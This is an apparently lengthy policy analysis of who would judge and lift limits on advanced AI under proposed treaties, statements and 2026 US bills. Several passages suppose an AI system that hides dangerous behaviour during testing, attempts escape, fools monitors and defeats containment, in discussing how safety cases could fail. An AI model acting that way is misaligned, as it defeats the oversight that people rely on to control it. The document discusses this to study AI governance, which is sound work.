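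The two figures may refer to different events. Core damage means a reactor's fuel has overheated and broken down, but the containment building may still keep most of the radioactive material inside, as it did at Three Mile Island in 1979. A limit on major releases would therefore be lower than a limit on core damage. AI treaty drafters would have to decide whether a loss of control is more like core damage or a major release. It is closer to a major release if nothing could contain the system afterwards.

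The harm could also be far greater than that of any reactor accident. If a loss of control killed all 8 billion people, a risk of 0.002 per cent would mean an average of 160,000 deaths a year from each system. A loss of control might be less severe, but the essay proposes the treaty to prevent extinction, so a limit taken from power stations may be much too high.

The limit also applies to each model separately, and the treaty sets no limit on the total risk. If regulators approved 100 independent systems, each exactly at the limit, the combined risk would be about 0.2 per cent a year, or 2 per cent over a decade. Approving one system also doesn't protect people from another that someone builds illegally, since the Time essay itself points out that one friendly AI doesn't necessarily stop unfriendly ones.

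### Why a safety record cannot show it

The obvious way to test whether a system meets the limit would be to run it and count the failures. If the yearly risk is p, the chance of getting through n independent system-years without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. To exclude a risk of p with 95 per cent confidence, testers need enough failure-free system-years to bring that chance down to 5 per cent. This happens when np is about 3, so they need about 3/p system-years, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

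For a limit of 0.002 per cent, n is 3/0.00002, or 150,000 system-years without a loss of control. The looser core-damage goal would still require 30,000 system-years. Nuclear engineers could not show that they meet the stricter limit this way either, because the world's roughly 400 power reactors would need more than three centuries to accumulate 150,000 years of operation.

An AI developer could run 150,000 copies of a model for one year, but this would not meet the rule's assumption of independent trials under the conditions of later use. The copies share the same weights and so the same hidden flaws. If the model would seize power only when it had a real chance of succeeding, all the copies might behave well throughout the trial and then fail together in later use.

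The trial could also cause the loss of control it was meant to rule out. If the true risk were exactly 0.002 per cent per system-year, 150,000 independent system-years would produce three losses of control on average, with a 95 per cent chance of at least one.

### Showing safety by argument

Defenders of a numerical limit can reply that no regulator would ask for such a record. Engineers estimate the risk of a rare reactor accident by working out which combinations of failures could cause it, then combining the measurable failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. A developer's safety case could similarly identify an AI system's hazards, model how each could lead to harm and assess the safeguards against them.

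Suppose a developer estimates that its system has a 1 per cent chance of trying to escape in any year. Its monitors miss one attempt in 50, and its containment fails one time in ten. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.02 by 0.1 gives 0.00002, or exactly 0.002 per cent. By the rule of three, the developer could support these figures, each with 95 per cent confidence, with three much smaller sets of tests:

- 300 system-years without an escape attempt
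- 150 staged attempts, all of which the monitors catch
- 30 staged attempts, all of which the containment stops

This is far more practical than 150,000 system-years, but the calculation is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. A system that can fool the monitors may also be better at escaping containment. If containment failed in half the cases the monitors missed, the risk would rise to 0.01 per cent, five times the limit, even though the developer had passed every test.

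The certifier must also allow for the possibility that the whole argument is mistaken. If there is a 1 per cent chance of this, and the yearly risk would then be 10 per cent, it adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk, which is 50 times the limit of 0.002 per cent. To keep this part of the risk within the limit, the certifier would have to be 99.98 per cent sure that the argument was sound. Few people could honestly claim such confidence about a new kind of system.

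A certifier would therefore have to answer several questions that calculation alone cannot settle:

- Has the developer missed a way in which the system could cause harm?
- Which of the probabilities come from measurements, and which are guesses?
- Could one cause defeat several safeguards at once?
- Will the system behave in use as it did in the tests?
- How much can the developer change the system before the case needs a new review?

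In the short term, the easiest safety case would argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Scholefield and colleagues report that the British institute has published a sketch of such an argument about hacking ability. Righetti considers tests more informative when a model does badly, because a model that cannot answer questions about biology probably cannot help to build a biological weapon, while one that answers them well may still be unable to help. Righetti suggests a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make such a weapon with a model's help, because policymakers would find the result hard to dismiss.

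These arguments stop working as models improve. In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, as Rozen reported. A developer can hardly claim that such a model is unable to hack, so it would have to argue that its safeguards will hold or that the model will not try to cause harm. Scholefield and colleagues describe mathematical models and formal proofs as possible evidence in the longer term. Until those are available, two competent institutes could disagree about the same safety case, which makes the treaty's lack of a voting rule more serious.

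### Aguirre's licences and hard limit

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, combines approval of individual systems with a limit that no single developer can get permission to exceed. He defines a safety guarantee as an estimate of how likely an event is, together with "a reason to believe that number". This definition is useful because a certifier could reject a low number that had no good argument behind it. But the plan refers only to "authorized levels" of risk without giving a number, so someone would have to set them.

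The rules depend on how strong a system is in autonomy, generality and intelligence. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* place the more powerful systems in three tiers:

| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in two of the three properties | Register with the national authority | Safety case and independent audits, approved by national authorities wherever people can use it |
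| Strong in all three (AGI) | National authority approves a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing that the risk of major harm is below authorised levels, plus features such as a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| Above 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP per second in use | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap |

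One country could therefore authorise training an AGI below the cap, although Aguirre argues elsewhere in the essay that full AGI must not be allowed. He expects heavy legal liability to discourage companies from trying until they can make such a system trustworthy. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A judge could also order a developer to stop, which is an outside check that the Conditional AI Safety Treaty lacks.

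The essay is also inconsistent about when the developer must prove safety. The main text calls for quantitative guarantees "before development" of the most dangerous systems, but the tiers require only an approved plan before training and don't require the guarantee until release. The stricter version fits Aguirre's reasoning better, since he warns that people will be under enormous pressure to use an expensive system once it exists, and that someone may leak or steal it.

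A safety case is not enough to approve a system above the cap; the cap itself must be raised. A new international agency would agree limits with the signatories and could raise them if a higher limit was "deemed safe and advisable", perhaps to the standard of "provable safety guarantees". Aguirre doesn't say who would make that judgment or how the signatories would vote. Elsewhere he writes that going further should follow a "meaningful global dialogue", but the agency's powers do not depend on one.

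The standard of proof is much higher than an estimate of 0.002 per cent backed by a plausible model. Aguirre hopes to prove mathematically that, for example, a person can always shut a system down. In 2025 engineers could do this for short programs and simple properties, and he expected AI tools to extend the method to much more complex ones. But a proof about one design would justify a higher limit only for that design, and a higher cap would apply to every developer. The licensing tiers reduce this danger because other developers would still need approval for their own systems below the new cap.

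The closest thing to a voting rule in Aguirre's plan is in a footnote about chips. A chip could need regular permission from a "governor" to keep running, and its designers could require signatures from a set number of several governors. If three of five governors had to sign, any three could keep a system running, and any three could stop it by refusing. The system would also stop if nobody acted. The choice of governors would matter as much as the number of signatures, and Aguirre notes that the default governor would be the company that sells the chips.

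## Scientific consensus and public consent as conditions without a named judge

Under the licensing plans, a developer knows which authority will read its safety case. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, sets two conditions for ending a ban but names nobody to judge whether they have been met. The institute's 2023 open letter has a similar gap, which the campaign group PauseAI partly fills in its own proposal.

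### What the Statement requires

The Statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence and sets two conditions for lifting it:

1. Scientists must have reached "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".
2. The public must have given its consent, which the Statement calls "strong public buy-in".

Both conditions must hold, so neither scientific agreement nor public support would be enough alone. The phrase "not lifted before" introduces them as minimum requirements. A government could accept that both had been met and still keep the ban, so someone with authority over the law would have to decide to end it.

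The word "will" makes the Statement's first condition harder to meet than "can" would. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a broader declaration that repeats both conditions but requires consensus that superintelligence "can be done safely and controllably". If researchers found a reliable method of control that doubled the cost of training, they might all agree that developers can build superintelligence safely, yet doubt that every company would pay for the method. That would satisfy the declaration but not the Statement. The difference may be unintentional, but experts would need to know which question they were answering. Predicting what companies will do also requires knowledge of law and business that most AI researchers don't have.

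The Future of Life Institute lists 134,015 signatures on its website, up from the almost 65,000 it reported in the month of the launch. An earlier count of 71,390 included 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit, called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They include Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from left and right. The list shows that many kinds of people want a ban, but it can't show that either condition for lifting one has been met.

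### The six-month pause of 2023

In March 2023, the institute's earlier letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. During that time, laboratories and independent experts would write and adopt shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and oversee. The letter said that any system following the protocols should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would also help policymakers set up regulators and track large concentrations of computing power. If the laboratories did not agree to pause, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium.

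The letter did not name the outside experts, as Fortune (2023) noted. It also had no rules for appointing them or for what would happen if they rejected the protocols in the sixth month. "At least" suggests that the pause would continue until the experts were satisfied, but the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) describe a pause "for 6 months", which suggests that training could resume on schedule. One critic doubted that any audit could prove a future system safe beyond a reasonable doubt. If so, the pause would have continued indefinitely under the first reading and ended after six months under the second.

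Nobody had to choose, because the leading laboratories did not pause. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the Future of Life Institute listed the letter's results: more than 30,000 signatories, a stronger draft AI law in the European Union, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings called by the White House. In another retrospective, the institute wrote that the most powerful systems were "still largely ungoverned" and that developers still needed shared, independently audited protocols.

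The letter did more to start a debate than to establish a procedure, but its exit condition was in one way easier to check than the Statement's, because an auditor can examine a written protocol. The Statement drops both the auditors and the six-month term. Dropping the term removed the risk that a ban would expire before anyone had solved the problem.

### PauseAI's agency and the pause button

PauseAI (2026) proposes an international AI Safety Agency modelled on the IAEA. In the previous year's more detailed version, PauseAI (2025), the agency would approve large training runs and the deployment of finished models, and hold regular meetings on the progress of safety research. Developers could train a general AI system above certain limits only if its safety "can be guaranteed". The limits were a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 10^25 FLOP of training, or an expected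 score above 86 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. PauseAI (2024) had used GPT-4, which scored about 86 per cent on that exam, as the benchmark for capabilities.

PauseAI accepts that the alignment problem may be unsolvable, in which case it would never permit the training. The 2025 version doesn't specify what would count as a guarantee or how the agency's members would vote on one. If they could not agree, the ban would presumably continue, since training requires approval.

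The 2026 version adds a consent rule under which a "sufficiently large coalition of opposing countries" could veto the deployment of a superhuman system even if it was safe. The coalition could also object to the instructions or values that developers had given the system. This is more definite than "strong public buy-in", because countries can be counted, but PauseAI gives no number. Governments would hold the veto, though they may not share their citizens' views, and it would apply to deployment, when the system already exists.

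The 2025 proposal for negotiating the treaty has a similar difficulty. PauseAI wanted a process that no single country could veto, but also one with "buy-in from all countries". If every country must agree, each one has a veto. PauseAI may have meant that most countries should go ahead with the treaty without a few holdouts and try to win them over later.

Joep Meindertsma of PauseAI also co-wrote a more technical plan, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). It describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips and their supply that would temporarily halt training above a compute threshold. An expert panel would meet regularly to revise the threshold, and regulators would be able to change it quickly. The model for this is the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update its compute thresholds without a full parliamentary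 vote.

The method Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest for revising the compute threshold would mainly lower it. The panel would adjust the threshold when a model reached a given level of performance with less computation than the previous best. If a result that once took 10^25 FLOP now took a quarter as much, the panel would have a reason to cut the threshold to about a quarter of its current level. Their proposal includes no corresponding result that would justify raising the threshold and no condition for ending the pause.

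Al Ramiah and colleagues are more specific about how the controls would work after someone had made a decision. Under offline licensing, each chip would have a fixed budget of computation and would shut down or slow sharply when the budget ran out, unless an authority renewed the licence. If the authority did nothing, training would stop. But they would also allow automatic renewals "under normal conditions", in which case the same hardware would let training continue unless the authority intervened.

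A separate control, model locking, would encrypt a trained model so that nobody could release it without a key. The keyholder might be a national regulator, a treaty organisation or a group of safety evaluators, and several parties might have to agree. For export controls, the paper suggests a Global AI Oversight Council under the G7, the OECD or the United Nations. The paper doesn't choose among these candidates or specify a voting rule for any of them.

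### Certifying a scientific consensus

In their review of treaty proposals, Scholefield and colleagues treat building scientific consensus as a separate process from auditing and verification. An auditor examines a particular system or protocol, while a finding of consensus is about what a whole profession believes, so someone has to decide whose opinions count. The same problem arises with MIRI's list of possible exit conditions, which includes a consensus on alignment methods.

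One possible measure of scientific consensus is the largest published survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. These researchers understand machine learning, but many have never worked on controlling advanced systems. Alignment researchers know more about control, but there are far fewer of them, and many chose the field because they were already worried about AI. Employees of the leading AI companies can study unreleased models, but they may lose money if the ban continues.

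The answer could depend on which experts are asked. Suppose a survey covers 1,000 conference authors, 90 per cent of whom think superintelligence would be safe, and 200 alignment specialists, 30 per cent of whom think so. Overall, 960 of the 1,200 respondents, or 80 per cent, would consider it safe, which might be taken as a broad consensus even though 70 per cent of the specialists did not share that view.

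The word "broad" does not imply a number either. In 2023, expert opinion clearly fell short of any reasonable threshold, because between 38 and 51 per cent of the survey's respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. A future survey in which 85 per cent were satisfied would be harder to judge. A yes-or-no question would also hide how much risk each expert accepted. Someone who tolerates a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe and someone who insists on the 0.002 per cent limit suggested for the Conditional AI Safety Treaty could both answer that a system was "safe".

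Whoever writes the survey questions also has considerable influence over the result. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task, and others when machines could fully automate every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, and of full automation of every occupation by 2116. The answers differ by 69 years, although the two questions describe similar achievements. A government that wanted to lift or keep a ban could try several wordings and publish the result that best suited its aim.

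Campaigners already use surveys selectively. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* states that 86 per cent of AI researchers believe the control problem is "real and important". That figure appears to include everyone in the 2023 survey who rated the problem at least moderately important. Only 54 per cent called it very important or one of the most important in the field. Both figures fairly describe researchers' concern, but neither shows how many would support a ban or what would persuade them to end one.

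Unlike a survey, a standing panel could examine why experts disagree. If 5 per cent of experts object because they have found a specific flaw, their view should carry more weight than their numbers alone would give it. The obvious candidate is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. The Assembly appoints its 40 members on the Secretary-General's recommendation, and they serve for three years in a personal capacity.

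The panel's mandate is to assess and synthesise existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. Its annual summary report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel could therefore report that researchers broadly agreed on a method of controlling superintelligence, or explain why they did not. It could not lift a ban, and advising governments to lift one would go beyond its mandate.

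Two other limits would affect the quality of the panel's findings. Its mandate covers only the non-military domain, so it might certify a consensus about civilian projects while armies ran less careful ones. It also has no power to inspect companies, so if the decisive evidence came from unreleased models, the panel would depend on what their developers chose to share.

A treaty could still use the panel by forbidding any vote on lifting the ban until the panel had published a finding. Governments would still be responsible for the decision. The General Assembly would probably have to widen the panel's mandate first. The panel also has weak standing with the US government, which voted against the appointment of its members in February 2026.

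### Certifying public support

The available polls measure support for a ban, not consent to end one. In October 2025 the institute published a survey of 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four per cent wanted work on superhuman AI suspended until the technology was proven safe, or banned outright (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Only 5 per cent supported the status quo, according to the forum thread *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025). The 64 per cent includes both people who would accept superintelligence once it was proven safe and people who might never accept it. The poll cannot show how many of them would agree to end a ban if scientists announced a consensus.

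The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, described the result as 64 per cent agreement with the Statement, but proof of safety is a different standard from broad scientific consensus. A later poll of 1,004 likely voters, reported in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, came closer to the Statement's wording, though its question omitted the second condition, public consent. In that poll, 69 per cent agreed that superintelligence should be prohibited until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely, and 9 per cent disagreed.

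A poll designed for the exit procedure would describe a particular project, with its known risks and expected benefits, and ask whether people wanted it to proceed. With 2,000 respondents, random sampling error would be minor, at about two percentage points either way. The result would depend much more on how the pollster described the risks and whether respondents had thought about the subject beforehand.

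Petitions are weaker evidence of public consent, because only supporters sign them. Ekō's *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026) says one million signatures would be "a powerful public mandate". A million signatures from around the world would represent about one person in 8,000, and companies could presumably collect as many for the opposite view.

A referendum or a vote of parliament would have more authority than a poll, but neither is easy to apply worldwide.

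| Method | In one country | Worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Poll | Quick and easy to repeat, but the pollster chooses the wording | Possible, though people in repressive states may not answer freely |
| Referendum | Gives every voter a say where the law allows one | No authority exists to run it |
| Vote of parliament | Uses an existing procedure and can attach conditions | Requires separate national votes, or a vote of governments |

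For a referendum, the drafters would need to decide how turnout affects "strong" support. If half the electorate voted and 60 per cent of them said yes, only 30 per cent of eligible voters would have approved. One model for a stricter test is Switzerland, where a constitutional amendment needs a majority of both voters and cantons. The United States, which has many of the leading developers, has no procedure for a national referendum and would have to create one or use another method.

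Parliaments can hold hearings, question scientists and approve a project with conditions. But voters choose their representatives on many issues, and a majority of seats may not reflect a majority of the public. In Britain's 2024 election, Labour won 63 per cent of House of Commons seats with about 34 per cent of the vote. A government with such a majority could lift a ban that most people wanted to keep. A sensible rule might require both a parliamentary vote and consistent support in independent polls.

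If consent were measured nationally and Americans voted to proceed, people in Kenya would face the same risk of losing control without having had a vote. A worldwide poll could weight each person equally, but India and China would then make up about a third of the total. A United Nations vote would weight each government equally, but the 97 least populous of the 193 member states, a majority, have less than a tenth of the world's people. The Statement is compatible with all three methods.

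### Whether to name the judge

The best argument for naming no judge is that a public statement serves a different purpose from a treaty. The Statement's declared aim is to create "common knowledge" that many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. If each knows that the others agree, a politician can support a ban without appearing eccentric. Every added detail gives someone a reason not to sign. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed the Statement, but they might well disagree about giving a UN body control over American technology.

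*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has similarly varied endorsers, including the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Progressive Democrats of America, ControlAI and PauseAI. Another campaign, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, openly made the same choice, endorsing no specific prohibition and leaving the definitions to "scientific-diplomatic dialogues".

It may also be too early to write a good procedure. In an online discussion of MIRI's treaty, one participant argued that a governing body could make reasonable judgements once developers began to produce credible safety cases, and that being more specific now would be pretence. This is persuasive about the technical evidence, which nobody can list in advance, but less so about rules for voting and appointments, which diplomats regularly settle before they know what a body will have to decide. The participant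 was also defending a treaty that already names a governing body.

In October 2026, AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both signed the Statement, joined 400 scientists in calling for a global oversight body, according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* (2026). This fits the view that a coalition can agree on a goal first and design the institutions later, though an oversight body would not necessarily have power over a ban.

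Critics of the Statement thought its lack of a procedure for judging the conditions was a reason not to sign. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, objected when it was published that it was too vague to turn into policy. A related objection, also raised in the dispute over exempt laboratories, is that the prohibition would prevent the research needed to lift it, so the first condition, scientific consensus, could never be met.

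The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a signatory, had described the proposal differently in a comment released with the Statement. He called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a requirement for adequate safety measures on a technology that its own developers consider dangerous. This is a reasonable answer to people who think the signatories oppose superintelligence forever, but it leaves open who would decide that the measures were adequate. Bengio addressed the second condition in a comment quoted in BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*. He wanted the public to have "a much stronger say" in decisions about the future but did not propose how it would exercise that say.

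Without a named judge, companies and campaigners could each declare the result they wanted. A company might survey its own engineers, find that 90 per cent considered its design safe, cite a favourable public poll and announce that both conditions were met. Campaigners could reply with a letter from 500 worried professors and a poll with different wording. Both could cite real evidence, and nothing in the Statement would show which was right.

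The result would depend on who had the power to lift the ban. If lifting it required the agreement of many governments, any of them could point to the remaining dissenters and refuse. If one government could lift it alone, that government could accept the company's evidence and let the project start before anyone had resolved the dispute. A legislature that adopted the Statement's wording could reduce this danger by naming a scientific body to report on scientific consensus, choosing a method of measuring public consent, and keeping the ban in force until it had both results.

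## Regulators and fixed waiting periods in American proposals of 2026

The Statement on Superintelligence names nobody who could end its ban. Several American texts of 2026 do name an official or set a period of time, but most of them restrict something much narrower than the development of superintelligence:

- The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would forbid companies to release an advanced model without approval.
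- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, hold models to government safety standards and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block dangerous models but would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposes that companies wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
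- A package of California bills, introduced on 7 December, would establish a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared the three federal bills in early December, when Congress had passed none of them.

### One official in the Commerce Department

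All three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models. Under the SAFE AI draft, the Secretary of Commerce could block a release. This decision rule is simpler than any in the treaties because one person decides. But the Secretary, who is nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate, can be dismissed by the President at any time, and the President may want a particular company's model released or blocked.

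The bills differ in who tests the models. Under MONITOR and FRONTIER, independent verification organisations would evaluate them, and officials would rely on the results. Under SAFE, government evaluators would test a model both before a company used it internally and before the company released it. Internal use matters because a company can use a model to help develop its successor without releasing it.

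A developer also needs to know what would get a block lifted. Under SAFE, it could aim to meet the safety standards, although the Secretary could still stop a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft's emergency power instead applies to models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to Jacobs in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). An emergency order would presumably end when the Secretary accepted that the danger had passed. Under FRONTIER, which has no binding federal standards, a developer might have to negotiate an end to a block.

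In June, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote that releases should be "blocked or reversed" if models failed to meet high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). This wording puts the burden of proof on the developer.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a draft bill that Anthropic showed to lawmakers would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. A harmless model that could help design a dangerous successor might not count as an imminent risk. A block would also be easy to end, because the developer would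 only have to show that the risk was no longer imminent.

Amodei's November plan uses a third standard, "an unacceptable risk to the public", which leaves the regulator to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### When the regulator does not answer

MONITOR requires a license before release, so a model would normally stay off the market until the regulator approved it. If the government has only a power to block, the company can go ahead until the government uses it. SAFE combines the two approaches by requiring testing before deployment and having the Secretary decide separately whether to block. Hashim and colleagues do not report a deadline for the regulator's decision under any of the three bills.

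A deadline can weaken a licensing system. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal legislation would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed American safety institute, to evaluate a model before release. But CAISI could not block the model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed the deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the requirement would therefore bind only as far as CAISI could keep up. If companies submitted six models at once and CAISI had the staff to evaluate only four in time, the other two could be released without a finished evaluation.

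MIRI's September treaty draft has a similar rule for medium-sized training runs, but its agency can give notice that it needs more time. Anthropic's draft bill instead sets a deadline for evaluators, who would have to report any imminent risk they found to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment.

The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately after SAFE passed, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem.

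### Who could reverse a decision

Under general American law, a company can usually ask a federal court to set aside an agency's decision, unless Congress has provided otherwise. The court considers whether the agency followed the law and gave adequate reasons. It doesn't normally decide for itself whether a product is safe. A company that won might therefore get a new decision from the same regulator instead of permission to release its model.

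People who thought the regulator had approved a dangerous model would find it harder to sue. They would have to show that the approval threatened them with a concrete and imminent injury, and a small chance of a worldwide catastrophe might not qualify. If it did not, courts would be more useful for ending restrictions than for keeping them.

Jacobs's office promises "due process" in the SAFE AI Act, and Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, doubts that a process can achieve this. He argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that contested judgement calls are unavoidable while the science of assessing AI risk is so immature. He still supports a government power to block, because the alternative is trusting companies to weigh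 risks to the public against their own benefits.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so a state restriction could stay in place after the federal government had lifted its own. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have pre-empted some state laws. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes that version as a way to avoid a patchwork of state regulations, and *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the same version, reports that its pre-emption covered three specific functions.

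If California adopted its moratorium and Congress passed MONITOR, federal approval to release a model would not allow the developer to use that model for self-improvement in California. Many leading developers are based there, though they might be able to move the work to another state.

### Limits on the pace of progress

A regulator can also restrict how fast AI improves without blocking any particular model. Under SAFE, CAISI could require companies to set and follow limits on how quickly their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues believe would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. If companies proposed their own limits, the effect would depend largely on whether CAISI could reject limits that were too loose.

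A limit on growth works partly as a timer, because it may later allow systems that it forbids this year. Suppose that researchers had a reliable measure of capability and CAISI allowed capability to double once a year. After five years, companies could legally have systems 32 times as capable as today's, and after ten years more than 1,000 times. The limit might eventually permit superintelligence without anyone having decided that it was safe. To prevent this, the law would need to set a maximum level of capability as well as a limit on growth.

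In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. More than 1,300 people signed it, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The statement proposes no restriction for an authority to end.

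The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill written in response, is also a preparatory step. It would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can research and develop their successors. A regulator would need that information to set a limit on growth or to judge whether the limit was working.

### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of powerful AI are great, and that careful companies can build it safely. But he wants to slow recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models, before it can run without human involvement or understanding.

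His proposed law would impose a wait of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" on a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities. During that time, a company could not use the model to make future models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

The wait ends automatically. No one has to find that the model is safe, and the agency has to act only if it wants more time. If a company finished training a model on 1 March and the wait was 60 days, the company could use the model to help develop its successor from 30 April unless the agency had intervened.

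Amodei's plan would also let the government block training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. The law would also block models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Both provisions would require someone to assess evidence, so the plan uses a timer for ordinary cases and a regulator for dangerous exceptions.

Someone would also have to decide when the waiting period applied. Because of the word "significantly", companies could release several modest improvements, each too small to trigger a wait. The starting date is uncertain too, because developers often continue to train a model after it has become useful. A company might declare training complete as early as possible and then refine the model during the 60 days. A law could prevent this by restarting the period after any major change, but an official would then have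 to decide which changes were major.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that safety and security researchers can use the new model during that time, so the company has a chance to learn something before the wait ends. The wait could grow longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

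Two of Anthropic's other voluntary steps end differently. The company has postponed the main training of its next model from November until at least January, and may delay it further. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its systems for detecting misuse improve, and Anthropic itself judges whether they have.

### How much delay a wait would buy

A company loses less than 60 days of research during a 60-day wait, because its researchers carry on with the previous model. Suppose the new model would let them work *r* times as fast as the old one. During a wait of *w* days they do what would have taken *w*/*r* days with the new model, so they lose *w*(1 − 1/*r*) days. In a 60-day wait, they lose 30 days if the new model would double their speed and 12 days if it would make them 25 per cent faster. The losses add up because every new generation has its own wait.

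Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the total delay in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project. Lifland used the project's modelling to estimate the delay to two earlier milestones.

| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
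|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

Both sets of estimates rest on the AI Futures Project's work, so they are not independent. Lifland's estimates are medians with high uncertainty. He also assumes, generously, that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement.

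Amodei wrote in his September essay that pacing could greatly reduce the risk if it provided "even an extra year or two". Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not provide that much time. Their two results imply that each additional day of waiting delays superintelligence by about two days. If that ratio held for longer waits, a one-year delay would require a waiting period of about six months. Under Amodei's plan, the agency could order a wait that long only by using its discretion to double or triple the initial period.

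Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposed that six more generations of Anthropic's models would lead to a system that the company could no longer stop. Six waits of 14 days would give humanity 84 days, if no progress happened during them. By the same method, waits of 60 to 90 days would give 360 to 540 days, but this is probably too high because research would continue during each wait. Häggström wants the companies to stop and argues that Anthropic should do so whether or not its competitors follow.

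Postponing a training run may have even less effect if other research continues. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's postponement of at least six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

### A timer or a judgement

The best argument for a timer is that everyone knows in advance when it will end. A company can plan its research around a 60-day wait, and an evaluator with access to its computer logs can check whether anyone used the new model too early. Nobody has to settle the disputes about evidence that make a risk limit hard to apply. The company also can't shorten the wait by hiding alarming test results, although it might hide them to avoid a longer one.

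Lifland's doubts about risk assessment strengthen this argument. Rather than Amodei's rule linking capability thresholds to safety, he prefers a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research. A cap, like a waiting period, restricts something inspectors can measure. If regulators cannot yet tell whether a model is safe, a rule that requires them to judge safety may lead to arbitrary decisions or let companies win every dispute.

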